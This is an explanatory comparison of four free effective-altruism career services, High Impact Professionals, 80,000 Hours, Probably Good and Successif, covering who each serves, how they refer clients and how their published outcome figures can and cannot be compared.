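# High Impact Professionals compared with 80,000 Hours, Probably Good and Successif

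## What does each of the four organizations offer?

High Impact Professionals (HIP) is a charity that helps people with substantial work experience move into jobs where they can do more good. 80,000 Hours, Probably Good and Successif are career services with a similar aim, and all four are free. They grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Members of the movement use the term "cause areas" for the broad problems they work on, such as global health, animal welfare and the risks from advanced AI.

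80,000 Hours (2026) argues that people spend a huge fraction of their time at work, that some careers do far more good than others, and that ordinary advisers rarely compare jobs by how much good they do. An adviser who does might redirect decades of someone's work in a few hours. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, donors pay for the free service because they expect many clients to do more good than they otherwise would have. This depends on the adviser knowing which jobs matter most, and the services disagree about that. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put its active effort into AI, while HIP and Probably Good leave the choice of cause to the client.

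### The gap for mid-career people

80,000 Hours is the oldest of the four, and for years it focused on young people. In 2020, more than half of its effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had some chance of entering one of its priority careers. That year it described what it could not do with about 14 staff, and said it hoped others would serve groups including people over 35, "and especially over 40".

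80,000 Hours is named for the number of hours in a working life, so people halfway through their careers began asking for "40,000 hours" advice. In a forum thread titled *20,000/40,000 Hours*, one participant explained that there was so little of it because an adviser has to learn the particulars of each person's situation. Promising graduates can all use much the same guidance. But someone who has gained languages and contacts through years of work on clean-water and hand-washing campaigns may do better moving into anti-smoking work than starting from nothing in AI. Another participant doubted that older people were harder to help, since they have fewer options left to weigh.

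Martyna, a senior user-experience designer, made the same plea from experience in *We need 40,000h or maybe even 20,000h*. Martyna had found EA late and settled on donating part of a salary because no suitable job seemed within reach. Devon Fritz, who had recently co-founded HIP, replied that he had thought of starting a "40K" himself, but that calls with mid-career people were not a focus of HIP. He wrote that finding them a specific job was often difficult because their skills were specialized and many could not move or needed a certain salary.

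In his April 2022 post *Mid-career people*, Ben Snodin urged this group to consider switching anyway. He had gone into EA research after a doctorate and five years in finance, and much of the post lists his mistaken beliefs from before the move, such as that he lacked the credentials and that nobody would have time to talk to him. He thought there was too little advice for mid-career people, and by the end of June he and Claire Boine had put up a website offering advice from one or the other of them.

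That site was very probably EA Pathfinder, now called Successif, though neither side states the connection outright. Successif says it started in May 2022 under the earlier name, and it was set up for the same people. In 2023, HIP commented on Successif's introductory post but left "Claire" to speak for Successif.

### Who founded them and who runs them

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, according to the encyclopedia entry *Benjamin Todd*. It began as a student society in Oxford, which Todd built up after finding the university's career advice inadequate. Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024, according to the organization's review of 2023 to mid-2025. The organization's staff had grown to 50 by its *Half-year update* (2026).

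The brothers Omer and Sella Nevo founded Probably Good in response to the 2020 list of gaps. They had given career advice locally for several years and had helped found Effective Altruism Israel. After reading the list, they asked 80,000 Hours how a new organization could fill some of the gaps. At its launch, Probably Good said they wanted a more general service for people who did not fit 80,000 Hours' priorities.

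HIP came out of the 2021 incubation program of Charity Entrepreneurship (now Ambitious Impact), which researches ideas for new charities and trains founders to carry them out. Fritz and his co-founder Federico Speziali received $100,000 for their first year. HIP initially aimed at people who expected to do good outside working hours, by donating money or lending their skills, and its first pilot helped them hold fundraising events at their companies. It only later began helping people change careers. By August 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship's *High Impact Professionals* listed a team of three, with a talent directory and a new course for professionals alongside the fundraising.

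Nina Friedrich is now HIP's executive director, according to *Announcing The High-Impact Professional's Playbook* (Fritz, 2026). Fritz has most recently been chief operating officer and head of grantmaking at Ambitious Impact, which incubated HIP, and he is giving his book's royalties to HIP.

### Six weeks with HIP

High Impact Professionals (HIP) runs its online course, the Impact Accelerator Program (IAP), in rounds. Applications for the latest round closed on September 20, 2026, and the round runs from October 26 to December 6. HIP asks for mid-career or senior people who do not already work at a high-impact organization and who have given some thought to how they could do the most good. It encourages people who don't meet these guidelines to apply anyway if they think they would benefit.

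Each participant then spends two to three hours a week working alone and 1.5 hours with a small group, for a total of 21 to 27 hours over the six weeks. The individual work comes from a workbook, according to HIP's funding appeal, *Impact Accelerator Program*. It includes reading about how to compare options and taking action. In 2023 the suggested actions were modest, such as donating to an effective charity and discussing the reasons, or applying to volunteer.

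The group sessions mix discussion with coaching. In what HIP calls mastermind sessions, members take turns presenting their plans, obstacles and doubts, and the others give detailed feedback. Participants also meet one-on-one with each other and with the facilitators, and HIP may add sessions on topics a cohort asks for, such as job search or what recruiters look for.

By the end of the course, participants should have a personal plan with concrete steps and have taken the first one. HIP seems to have moved the course further toward planning and action over time. HIP's *Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals*, which announced a round in the summer of 2023, described two weeks on the principles of EA, two on the paths open to professionals and two on the barriers they face. The current topics start with paths, then move on to writing the plan and carrying it out.

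HIP runs extra group sessions in the months after the sixth week and holds regular meetings for alumni. It also marks graduates' profiles in its Talent Directory, where employers look for candidates.

People who want to start an organization can take HIP's entrepreneurship track. It includes everything in the standard course, but participants are grouped with other aspiring founders, and the facilitator has experience founding organizations in this field. HIP also introduces participants to incubators and advisers and helps them work out which kind of venture would suit them.

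### An application to 80,000 Hours

An application for a call with 80,000 Hours takes about ten minutes, and software reviews it first. 80,000 Hours developed the criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 advising calls. If the organization is highly confident that a staff member would make the same decision as the software, that decision can stand without staff review. Staff review many of the other applications, and applicants can ask for a second review.

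80,000 Hours wants people who make social impact a main career goal, already know the basic ideas and hope to work on its priority problems, especially AI. It also looks for the ability to excel in a demanding career. The outcome can also depend on whether an adviser happens to know of a suitable job or contact that month. Criteria drawn from past decisions may disadvantage older applicants, because 80,000 Hours favored people under 35 for years. It periodically checks the software against staff judgment and for fairness, and it says that employers it works with are often keen to find experienced people.

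Successful applicants choose an adviser, send more information and have a video call. The adviser goes through their options, suggests next steps and may introduce them to experts or hiring managers. The adviser sometimes stays in touch, but often there is only one call. 80,000 Hours is most willing to arrange another when something has changed, for instance when a client has narrowed the options to two or three and is stuck. Follow-up calls are limited largely by capacity. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours had four advisers and planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter, or about 75 each.

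80,000 Hours offers an AI adviser that people can use without applying. Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) introduced it in September in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, after a test version the previous winter. The adviser is a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's model Claude Fable and can search the organization's job board. It keeps a record of a user's skills and interests, and it can send emails about approaching deadlines. Users can also choose to pass their details to the organization's headhunters.

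80,000 Hours' sign-up page, *Personalised career advice*, describes the chatbot as "trained on our research", which is a little generous, because Addison and colleagues didn't train the underlying model, Claude. Claude's general training had already covered much of the organization's published material, and the team instructed the chatbot to search when details or recent changes matter. Most of their work went into writing those instructions and testing. In one test, they simulate a user who rightly suspects that a job is out of reach, and check that the chatbot doesn't respond with empty encouragement.

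JP Addison, who wrote the announcement, has seen the chatbot produce badly calibrated statements and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. Users gave it an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 responses, but the rating question appears only after the chatbot's fourth message, so the average excludes anyone who stopped sooner. The chatbot will help users look for a job in animal welfare if they want one, but it will bring up AI safety if they ask which cause to choose.

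### Probably Good's guides

Probably Good intended most of its audience to start by reading. At launch, it planned an introductory career guide, profiles of careers that 80,000 Hours was not covering, and guides for people in particular situations, such as being tied to one country or wanting to do some good from inside a large corporation. It planned to offer only a few one-on-one consultations at first, and possibly a job board later.

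The founders called their approach agnostic. When a recommendation depends on an unsettled moral or factual question, the adviser is supposed to say which assumptions make the path promising and let the client judge. The founders did not apply this approach to questions that good evidence has already settled.

Probably Good's name was part of how it conveyed the uncertainty of its advice. Several forum readers disliked the name, one of them because it suggested a lack of ambition. A founder answered that he worried more about people trusting the advice too much. In his consultations, he explained the uncertainty in the first few minutes because it was very hard to correct a client's expectations after half an hour.

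### Successif's mentoring

In 2023 Successif matched each client with a mentor, who held calls with them throughout the career change. The mentor started from the client's aptitudes, meaning what they did very well or could learn to do very well, and then looked for problems where those aptitudes were useful. This approach came from the EA writer Holden Karnofsky. An experienced project manager, for example, might be more useful keeping an AI evaluation team on schedule than retraining as a researcher. Successif was also willing to recommend an intermediate job. A client who wanted to audit AI systems for catastrophic risks might first take an ordinary AI auditing job to build a stronger record.

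Much of Successif's mentoring dealt with clients' fears about lower pay, moving a family, or becoming junior again after years of running things. Successif found that many of them mainly needed someone to tell them they were allowed to leave. It based these lessons on 102 former advisees, 24 of whom it had interviewed in depth, and it ran an anonymous survey twice a year. It was also collecting cases of people who had moved from other fields into AI jobs, to learn how they had done it.

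Alongside its calls, Successif offered workshops (some for women only), training and peer support groups. HIP said at the time that its own course had "decent overlap" with these, especially in peer support. These services may well have changed since 2023, as Successif was already building a separate track for AI jobs and opened an AI program that October.

### What a group can do and what a call can do

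A group that meets every week gives its members deadlines, because someone who tells the others about a plan to contact two charities will have to say next time whether they did it. High Impact Professionals credits its results partly to participants who push each other to do more. Before the IAP existed, a commenter under Snodin's post hoped to take 80,000 Hours' eight-week career course with other mid-career people so that they could encourage one another. Members also learn from hearing about problems they haven't faced yet. Under Martyna's post, one reader objected when people offered to continue the conversation in private, because others in the same position wanted to follow it.

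Martyna said that private conversations were much less intimidating, which is one advantage of a call over a group. A call can also offer more expertise, since a specialist adviser may know the hiring manager, while a cohort of capable outsiders may know almost nothing about who is hiring in AI policy. And a person who has to answer a job offer by Friday can't wait for the next round of a course. But a single call ends before the hard part starts, and in most cases nobody asks a month later what came of it. Repeated mentoring like Successif's provides both privacy and follow-up, though it takes far more staff time for each client.

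| Organization | Audience | Causes | Main format | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIP | Mid-career and senior professionals | Participant chooses | Six-week group course | Application, with flexible guidelines |
| 80,000 Hours | Students and professionals, typically 18–45 | Mainly AI | One call; AI adviser | Partly automated for calls; none for the AI adviser |
| Probably Good (at launch) | Broad, especially people outside 80,000 Hours' priorities | Client chooses | Online guides, some consultations | None for guides; consultations meant for strong candidates |
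| Successif (2023) | Professionals with five or more years' experience | Six areas, with a separate AI track | Repeated calls with a mentor | Experience, promise and some grasp of threats to humanity's survival |

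## Who serves which professional, and how do the services refer people?

Which service suits someone depends mostly on how much work experience they have and whether they want to work on AI:

| | Mainly AI | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced professionals | Successif | HIP |
| Students and professionals | 80,000 Hours | Probably Good |

Probably Good described some of this division in an early planning document. It noted that 80,000 Hours already did fairly well at serving people who wanted to work on threats to humanity's survival, but that people drawn to global health or climate change had fewer resources. The right-hand column has become more important since then because Successif and 80,000 Hours both now cover fewer causes.

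### Successif's restriction in 2023

In October 2023, Successif announced a program for people who already knew they wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and reserved most of its one-on-one advising for them. Everyone else could still join peer support and group coaching, and Successif said it might refer them to other organizations. Because mentoring was the core of its service, this change nearly ended its work on other causes. Successif now says its advising is for experienced professionals who want to move into technical AI risk work or AI policy.

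Successif said that more services for mid-career people had appeared and that its own team was particularly well placed to advise on AI. It also thought AI needed experienced people more urgently than other fields did, because there was little time to train newcomers if the danger was close. Experienced people could already manage a team, use their contacts and mentor younger colleagues.

Specializing let Successif study one job market closely. Its staff read organizations' strategy documents, interviewed experts and kept a database of AI roles, with the skills each role required and the questions interviewers often asked. They published only part of it because they didn't want to help people with no interest in reducing the risks get the same jobs. It would have been hard to keep up that level of detail for six causes. But an experienced person who wanted to work on pandemics, for example,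 would now usually not get a Successif mentor.

### 80,000 Hours' change of strategy in 2025

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept researching careers in many other areas. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced on March 20 that it would now put its active effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people are paid for. The organization thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, and that people had a chance to influence it before governments settled the rules. It didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well, so every article on another subject took time away from covering AI.

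80,000 Hours has since moved its expected dates for AGI slightly later. The version of the announcement on its own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026 and now refers to AGI within the next decade. The organization thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it doesn't give either period more than a 50% chance.

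After the change, 80,000 Hours stopped planning new articles on topics unrelated to AGI and said it would do little or no research on careers in other causes, though it kept its old guides online. Its job board still listed jobs outside AI, but set a higher bar for them. Its advisers, who had already favored people interested in AI, set a higher bar for applicants with other main interests but still planned to talk to some people considering problems such as animal welfare.

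80,000 Hours judges work by how much it would help AI go better, even if the work isn't about AI. Preventing engineered pandemics can count, for example, because AI may make biological weapons easier to design. The organization accepted that other causes would become more neglected. It suggested that someone might start a career service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and it pointed readers to Probably Good and to Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal welfare.

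Many readers were unhappy. In the comments under 80,000 Hours' announcement, a user called Rockwell found the new direction valuable, even exciting, but regretted the loss of a trusted service that covered many causes. 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building its reputation and its search ranking, and smaller groups couldn't replace those quickly. Rockwell wanted it to keep at least a lean version of the old service under the old name and launch the AI work under a new one. Håkon Harnes also suggested a separate brand for AI, and asked what would happen to the organization's credibility if AI progress leveled off. (It hasn't so far.)

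Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, said the group had been asking new members to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours at the end of its introductory course. It would now probably stop, and he didn't know where to send them instead. Nick Laing thought that sending people to 80,000 Hours would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch", since the advice could lead in only one direction. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda saw the announcement as an improvement because, if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was better to be open about them. Nanda is right about the value of openness, but Birnbaum's group still needed somewhere to refer its new members.

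80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and didn't rule one out. Cody Fenwick, replying for the organization, said the main decision was how to use its existing staff, website and connections. Arden Koehler, who led the web team, added that a new organization would take a lot of time and work when the matter was urgent, and that the existing site didn't convey how soon AI might change the world. Koehler accepted the risk to the organization's reputation. If AI progressed slowly, that would probably be worse for 80,000 Hours' impact but better for the world.

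A new brand for AI would have preserved the old name, but not much of the old service unless some staff had stayed to run it. Rockwell was asking for some staff to stay, and 80,000 Hours in effect replied that they could do more good working on AI. That reply is convincing to people who share its view of AI. Those who don't have lost an adviser either way, and are probably better off knowing that before they apply.

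Koehler also hoped that the change would attract older people, who had been less drawn to the earlier messaging and might respond to the urgency. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours said that its website was aimed mostly at the younger end of its typical age range of 18 to 45, but that its advisers and headhunters tried to cover the whole range. It now seeks many of the same people around age 40 as Successif does. 80,000 Hours thinks that younger people tend to be more willing to change careers, while older people can often contribute sooner. Contributing sooner should matter more if AGI may be only a few years away.

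### Sending clients to another service

Probably Good advises people who want a broad view of several causes and may then refer them to a specialist, according to its *We grew ~10x last year* (2026). 80,000 Hours says that when it declines an applicant, it often suggests someone else to talk to or offers resources such as a free book. Successif could refer people outside AI elsewhere, according to its 2023 announcement. It also encouraged its AI clients to apply to other organizations' training programs and helped them with the applications.

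In a 2025 memo, High Impact Professionals (HIP) encouraged other organizations to offer its programs to people in their networks and to refer outstanding candidates directly to the Impact Accelerator Program (IAP). HIP doesn't seem to have published anything about referring its own applicants to the other three services, though it may well do so privately.

None of the four appears to publish how many clients it refers, where they go or whether the next service accepts them. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether people 80,000 Hours turns down usually go on to Probably Good or give up.

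A referral may be little more than a link. When a forum user asked how to refer someone to Probably Good, Tom Rowlands replied that the person should apply in the usual way and name who referred them, and that he would look out for the name. This kind of referral is easy to arrange, but the client has to explain everything again and may be rejected a second time.

Friends and local groups also send people to these services. In a comment on the 2025 announcement, the user MichaelStJules suggested 80,000 Hours for AI and other existential risks, Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare, and Probably Good for everything else. That rule works well for the students Birnbaum had in mind, but it doesn't direct someone with 15 years of experience to HIP or Successif.

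### Putting candidates forward to employers

All four have also tried to match people with employers, which is a different kind of referral and the only kind for which figures are available.

HIP refers people mainly through its Talent Directory, which launched with about 600 people (High Impact Professionals, *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers*, 2023) and had more than 4,000 by September 2025. Employers can filter the profiles by experience, location, cause and familiarity with EA. They can also send HIP a job description and receive suitable profiles from the IAP and the rest of its network. With a candidate's consent, HIP may pass their details to partner organizations that recruit (High Impact Professionals, *Sign up for our Talent Directory*).

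High Impact Professionals knew of 22 hires through the directory by then, up from 12 at an earlier count in 2024. The 22 hires amount to about one for every 180 profiles. The true number is probably higher, because employers and candidates often report a hire months later or not at all. Still, someone who relies on a profile alone will probably wait a long time for a job.

The directory also has a section for people who nearly got a job elsewhere. An employer sends its unsuccessful finalists a private link, which they can use to add themselves as "top candidates". This takes the employer almost no effort and spares the next one some of the vetting. More than 200 people from about 40 organizations had joined by September 2025. HIP's director Nina Friedrich (2025) wrote in *More Sharing of Top Candidates* that she had not yet heard of a hire that came from this feature. Most of the candidates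 had joined that year, so it was early to judge.

80,000 Hours has a larger database and does more of the searching itself. An employer tells 80,000 Hours' headhunters what it needs, an AI system searches more than 16,000 candidates, and a headhunter refines the list. Lucia De Santis of 80,000 Hours reported in summer 2026 that the team had run 187 searches for 79 organizations in the previous quarter and had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. The team recruits only for organizations trying to make advanced AI go well, so it is of little use to someone looking for work in global health.

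About half the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in 80,000 Hours' database. De Santis called the breadth and quality of the data the team's biggest constraint, and was recruiting someone to improve the data, partly through partnerships with fellowships and like-minded organizations. HIP seems like a good partner because it already asks candidates for permission to share their details. For now, an experienced person interested in AI should join both databases.

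Successif offered employers a more specialized service in 2023, saying it could find people for AI jobs that were hard to fill and for projects they had put aside because the work required unusual skills. This should suit experienced people, who are more likely to have a rare combination of skills that a standard job ad wouldn't ask for.

Probably Good tried headhunting for 11 roles and shared more than 240 referrals with employers, or about 22 per role. It hasn't said how many led to a job. It has since paused headhunting so that its advisers, who had been doing it very part-time, could concentrate on advising, though it thinks a more ambitious version would probably be worth pursuing.

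Job boards leave the matching to the applicant. In *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, a forum discussion from July 2026, an adviser called Jian wrote that recommending three boards to everyone caused some friction in one-on-one calls. Conor Barnes, who runs 80,000 Hours' board, recommended that board to people who expect AI to transform the world in the coming years, and said others would find more variety elsewhere. Probably Good designed its board mainly for people considering a wide range of roles, including some with less certain impact, and offers a filter for the roles it is more confident about. Other organizations have asked to use its listings, so the same job may well appear on several boards.

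### Where the services overlap

The four services compete most directly for experienced people who want to work on AI. *Advisors*, a March 2026 directory of free help for people who want to contribute to AI safety, lists all four. A person with ten years of relevant experience could reasonably apply to all of them.

A group course and a specialist adviser help in different ways, so using both wouldn't be entirely wasteful. HIP in particular relies on volunteers, who led almost all of its course groups in 2024 and 2025, when it had the equivalent of only 1.6 full-time staff. An experienced person with another cause in mind has much less choice. HIP and Probably Good are the main options among the four, and only HIP designs its services around experienced people.

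### Three invented clients

A security engineer who has spent 12 years at a bank and has decided to work on AI risk, for example, should apply to Successif and 80,000 Hours at the same time, since both fit. 80,000 Hours usually replies within about two weeks and doesn't accept everyone. It asks applicants with a job offer about to expire to say so in the form and send an email. A call there is most useful for introductions to experts and hiring managers. Successif is better suited to helping over the following months, and its AI program included skills assessments and mock interviews when it began.

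In the meantime, the engineer can use 80,000 Hours' AI adviser, pass their details to its headhunters and fill in a Talent Directory profile. High Impact Professionals' *Sign Up for the High-Impact Talent Directory* lists information security among its skills. The IAP is optional here because part of it is for comparing paths, and the engineer has already chosen one. It would be more useful if the engineer kept putting off applications and wanted a group to hold them accountable. Probably Good would add the least, and might well refer the engineer to one of the specialists.

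The choice is harder for a 50-year-old hospital manager who wants to do more good but can't decide between global health, pandemic preparedness and AI. Probably Good should come first, because its advisers can compare all three and the manager doesn't have to wait for a course to begin. The IAP should come next, because High Impact Professionals' *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program* invites "EA-aligned" professionals who have already thought about how to do the most good. A call with Probably Good would be a decent start on that thinking, and there should be time for it before the next round starts. HIP has also piloted a self-guided version with a workbook and weekly reminders, which might suit the manager's hospital hours if HIP offers it again.

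After the course, the route depends on which cause the manager has chosen. For AI, the next step would be to apply to Successif and 80,000 Hours, perhaps aiming to run operations at a research organization. For pandemics, 80,000 Hours is still worth trying, as it continues to cover biosecurity in a world with advanced AI. By Barnes's count, 133 of the 287 biosecurity roles posted on its job board in 2025 were specifically for people with at least five years' experience. For global health, the manager would do better to stay with HIP and Probably Good.

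80,000 Hours believes that AI is the most pressing problem by a considerable margin, and it looks for applicants who are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress. The manager would probably hear a good case for AI on a call, but could judge it better after talking to someone who doesn't start from that view. There are still reasons to call 80,000 Hours sooner. It tells people not to let being undecided stop them from applying, and it considers choosing a problem one of the things its calls help with most. It also speaks to people late in their careers, although 50 is above its typical age range.

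A lawyer with eight years at a commercial firm who wants to work on global health should start with Probably Good's advisers and job board, then apply for the IAP. Past participants in that course have moved into global health jobs at GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Malaria Consortium. 80,000 Hours is unlikely to offer the lawyer a call, though its general career guide and planning template are useful for any cause. Successif is a realistic option only if the lawyer becomes interested in AI policy.

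The lawyer can begin without resigning. HIP helps organizations find skilled volunteers among IAP participants, and its Talent Directory launched with a separate list of experienced people willing to join a charity's board. HIP also supports people who keep a well-paid job and donate part of their salary. If the lawyer had only two years' experience, Probably Good would be the natural choice.

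## What do the published results show, and can they be compared?

People do move into new jobs after using these services, but the published figures don't show which service makes the most difference. Nearly all of the figures come from the organizations themselves, and each organization counts something different:

| Organization | Main figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| HIP | 97 of 569 course participants (August 2026) | Known moves into careers HIP considers high-impact |
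| Probably Good | More than 85 people since late 2024 | Moves into careers it considers impactful, across all its services |
| 80,000 Hours | 76% of people advised | People who said they had changed their plans to something higher-impact |
| Successif | Over 400 sessions with more than 200 people (July 2025) | Advising delivered |

### HIP's falling percentage

HIP publishes a running total for the IAP when it invites new applications. The share of participants who had moved into a high-impact career fell from about 33% in summer 2024 to 17% in August 2026.

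| Date | Rounds | Participants | Had moved | Share | Others taking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 2 | 49 | 16 | 33% | 16 |
| Late 2024 | 3 | 95 | 26 | 27% | 43 |
| Spring 2025 | 4 | 143 | 38 | 27% | 70 |
| February 2026 | 7 | 359 | 76 | 21% | 167 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 359 | 79 | 22% | 160 |
| August 2026 | 9 | 569 | 97 | 17% | 215 |

The latest drop is mostly due to timing. In May 2026, High Impact Professionals knew of 79 moves among 359 people. By August, it had added 210 people from two more rounds, which ended in May and on August 23. People in the later round had had almost no time to find a job. If none of the 210 had moved yet, the share for the first seven rounds would have risen to 27%.

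Timing explains the earlier decline less well. In spring 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) knew of 38 moves among the 143 people in its first four rounds, or 27%. By May 2026, the 216 people in the next three rounds could account for at most 41 of the 79 moves, a rate of 19%, unless HIP had removed many of the original 38 from its list. The later group had had about as long to find jobs as the first group had in spring 2025. So the rate probably did fall, although chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. The initial 33% is even less certain, since three fewer moves would have brought it down to 27%.

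Larger rounds may have been less selective, but HIP doesn't appear to publish its acceptance rate, so outsiders can't check. The first round had about 20 people and the fourth had 50 (High Impact Professionals, 2024). The next three rounds averaged 72, and the latest two averaged 105. In 2024, HIP thought the course would most help people who "haven't yet taken many significant steps" toward a high-impact career (High Impact Professionals, 2024), but the 2026 invitations no longer mention this. This change in its guidelines should have raised the success rate, because people who have already taken such steps should be closer to a new job.

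The job market may also have become harder. According to Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, a job in AI risk can attract hundreds of applicants, sometimes more than a thousand. The market may be even harder for junior people. The forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes AI safety organizations that can't take on many juniors because they have too few senior people to supervise them. But those organizations mainly need senior researchers, and many of HIP's participants gained their experience in other fields.

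HIP could also be missing more of the moves as its alumni multiply. It plans to improve its follow-up with them in 2026.

A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the course has become less useful. The first four rounds led to about 10 known career moves each by spring 2025, and the next three to as many as 14 each by May 2026. Running totals can't show whether the later participants were less promising or slower to find work. HIP could answer much of this question by publishing how many people from each round had made a career move a year after it ended.

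The people "taking steps" won't necessarily move later. High Impact Professionals counted 167 of them in February 2026 and 160 in May among the same 359 participants, with only three more moves. Plans are an even weaker guide. In spring 2024, High Impact Professionals reported that nearly all participants planned to change careers within about six months.

### The $2.5 million estimate

High Impact Professionals estimates that in 2025 it supported more than 50 career transitions, mainly through the IAP, and about 70 new pledges to donate. It values its counterfactual impact (what would not have happened without it) at $2.5 million, which gives a multiplier of 16.2.

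A multiplier like this is normally the estimated value divided by the cost, so HIP's cost would have been about $154,000, or roughly $3,000 per transition. This is very cheap, partly because volunteers lead most of the groups, and such a small budget can't include much for their time.

Pledges account for only about 10% of HIP's impact, according to its memo *Learnings from running programs for busy people (MCF 2025 memo)*. To value them, HIP uses assumptions from Giving What We Can (GWWC), which runs the 10% Pledge, a promise to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Eighteen of the 2025 pledges were 10% Pledges. HIP projects that the pledges alone will raise more for such charities than HIP spends in a year, which would cover its costs even if the career changes were worth nothing.

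The rest of the estimate depends mostly on what a career change is worth. HIP's co-founder Devon Fritz said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that HIP considers how much the course contributed to the person's switch, then asks the new employer how much better this candidate is than the next best one. If the difference is tiny, HIP doesn't think it has provided much value. HIP deserves credit for applying such a demanding test. But the employer has to judge someone it has just chosen to hire, and HIP then has to express the difference in dollars.

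In 2024, High Impact Professionals estimated 36 career changes and more than $1.8 million in impact. That is about $50,000 per career change, including pledges, and the 2025 figures give almost the same amount. The dollar total therefore mostly reflects the number of career changes and adds little evidence beyond that count.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) estimates its own 2025 multiplier at 7 in its *2025 Impact evaluation*. GWWC mainly estimates donations, while High Impact Professionals (HIP) mainly estimates the value of people's work, so a dollar given to HIP doesn't necessarily do more than twice as much good as one given to GWWC. GWWC also lists HIP as a program it supports, but it doesn't evaluate individual charities, so the listing isn't an independent check on these numbers.

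In its summary of 2025, HIP doesn't report how many of the 50 transitions were into AI safety. Its invitations give examples from several causes, including GiveWell, Malaria Consortium and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training program for AI safety researchers. A donor interested only in AI can't tell whether five or 30 of the transitions are relevant.

Neel Nanda raised a related problem when donating $50 to HIP's 2024 funding appeal, *Impact Accelerator Program*. Nanda found 16 moves out of 49 extremely impressive but asked what HIP meant by "high-impact" jobs, because he wasn't sure he agreed with HIP about which jobs qualified. HIP's director, Nina Friedrich, replied that she looked forward to discussing it soon but didn't define the term there. HIP's examples also include people who start companies to donate the profits, and a new company may take years to make any. HIP did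 remove a few transitions from its count in 2025 because they hadn't worked out.

### Results from the other three

Probably Good reported in May 2026 that it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers over roughly a year and a half. This was 17 times the number in its previous evaluation period, which implies an earlier count of about five. More than 190 people had changed their plans, and more than 380 had taken smaller steps such as volunteering or learning a skill.

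It had also held more than 500 advising calls, but dividing 85 by 500 wouldn't give a success rate for the calls. Some of the 85 may have used only the job board or another service, and some people may have had several calls.

A reader asked Probably Good how it separated its own effect from what would have happened anyway. It said it asks people how likely they were to make the change without its help, and also considers their comments and which of its services they used. It called the method "very much a work in progress". Its effect is hard to isolate even in a clear success. For example, Aidan Alexander thanked Probably Good because FarmKind's first hire had heard of FarmKind through it, but that person might have found FarmKind some other way, or FarmKind might have hired someone nearly as good.

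80,000 Hours says that 76% of the people it has advised changed their plans to something higher-impact, and that 95% would recommend it to a friend. The 76% can't be compared directly with HIP's 17%, because a person can change their plans and never get the job. In an earlier survey of 80,000 Hours users, most of whom could take part without having had an advising call, the results depended heavily on the question. Of 2,138 respondents, 1,021 (48%) said the organization had increased their impact, but only 266 (12%) reported more than a 30% chance that it had caused them to take a new job or graduate course. The 30% threshold is generous, because it includes people who thought they would probably have made the same move anyway.

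Another 26 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact, for example by demoralizing them or leading them into a job that didn't suit them. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours cautioned that the people who answer such surveys may not be typical. Asking about harm was still useful, because career advice can also lead someone to leave a good career for months of rejections.

80,000 Hours has also tried weighting career changes by how much good they do. A researcher named Joel objected that the result depends mainly on how one ranks the causes, and that someone who doubts the danger from AI might value many of the changes at zero or less. The same objection applies to HIP's dollar estimate, though HIP's participants are spread over more causes.

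The number of successes an organization reports also depends on how it looks for them. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 40 people who had found an opportunity through its job board that year, and thought its records might be missing up to two-thirds of such cases. It then surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements. HIP and Probably Good might also find more successes by surveying employers.

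Successif doesn't seem to have published a count of transitions. Its July 2025 article gives four examples of job offers, including a school principal who was offered a research manager role at an AI governance think tank and a digital designer who became a project director at an AI alignment organization. These moves are impressive, but the total number of successes could be five or 100. When Successif introduced itself in 2023, a reader asked for case studies or data on its effects and got no reply in the thread. Another reader, who had worked at places that offered management coaching, warned that people often felt much improved without demonstrably becoming better managers.

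The four organizations work with different people, so their results would be hard to compare even if they all counted the same thing. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. It selects partly for the ability to excel, so many of the people it accepts would do well without a call. HIP's participants have agreed to spend at least 21 hours on changing their careers, so they are probably more determined than most people who would like a new job.

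### One new job, two transitions

Adding up the organisations' totals could count the same career change more than once. Suppose a logistics manager called Dana takes HIP's IAP in spring and decides to work on AI policy. A Successif adviser helps her prepare for interviews over the summer, and she joins a think tank in October. HIP counts one transition, and Successif could reasonably count one too. If Dana saw the vacancy on 80,000 Hours' job board, 80,000 Hours could count it as well.

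Asking Dana how much each service helped doesn't fully solve this. Say she had a 10% chance of moving on her own, 20% with either service alone and 70% with both. Given that she also used Successif, HIP raised her chance from 20% to 70%, so it can honestly claim 50 percentage points, and Successif can claim the same. Together they claim 100 points, though they raised her chance by only 60. If instead either service alone would have given her a 60% chance, each could claim only 10 points, and their total of 20 would be far below the actual 60.

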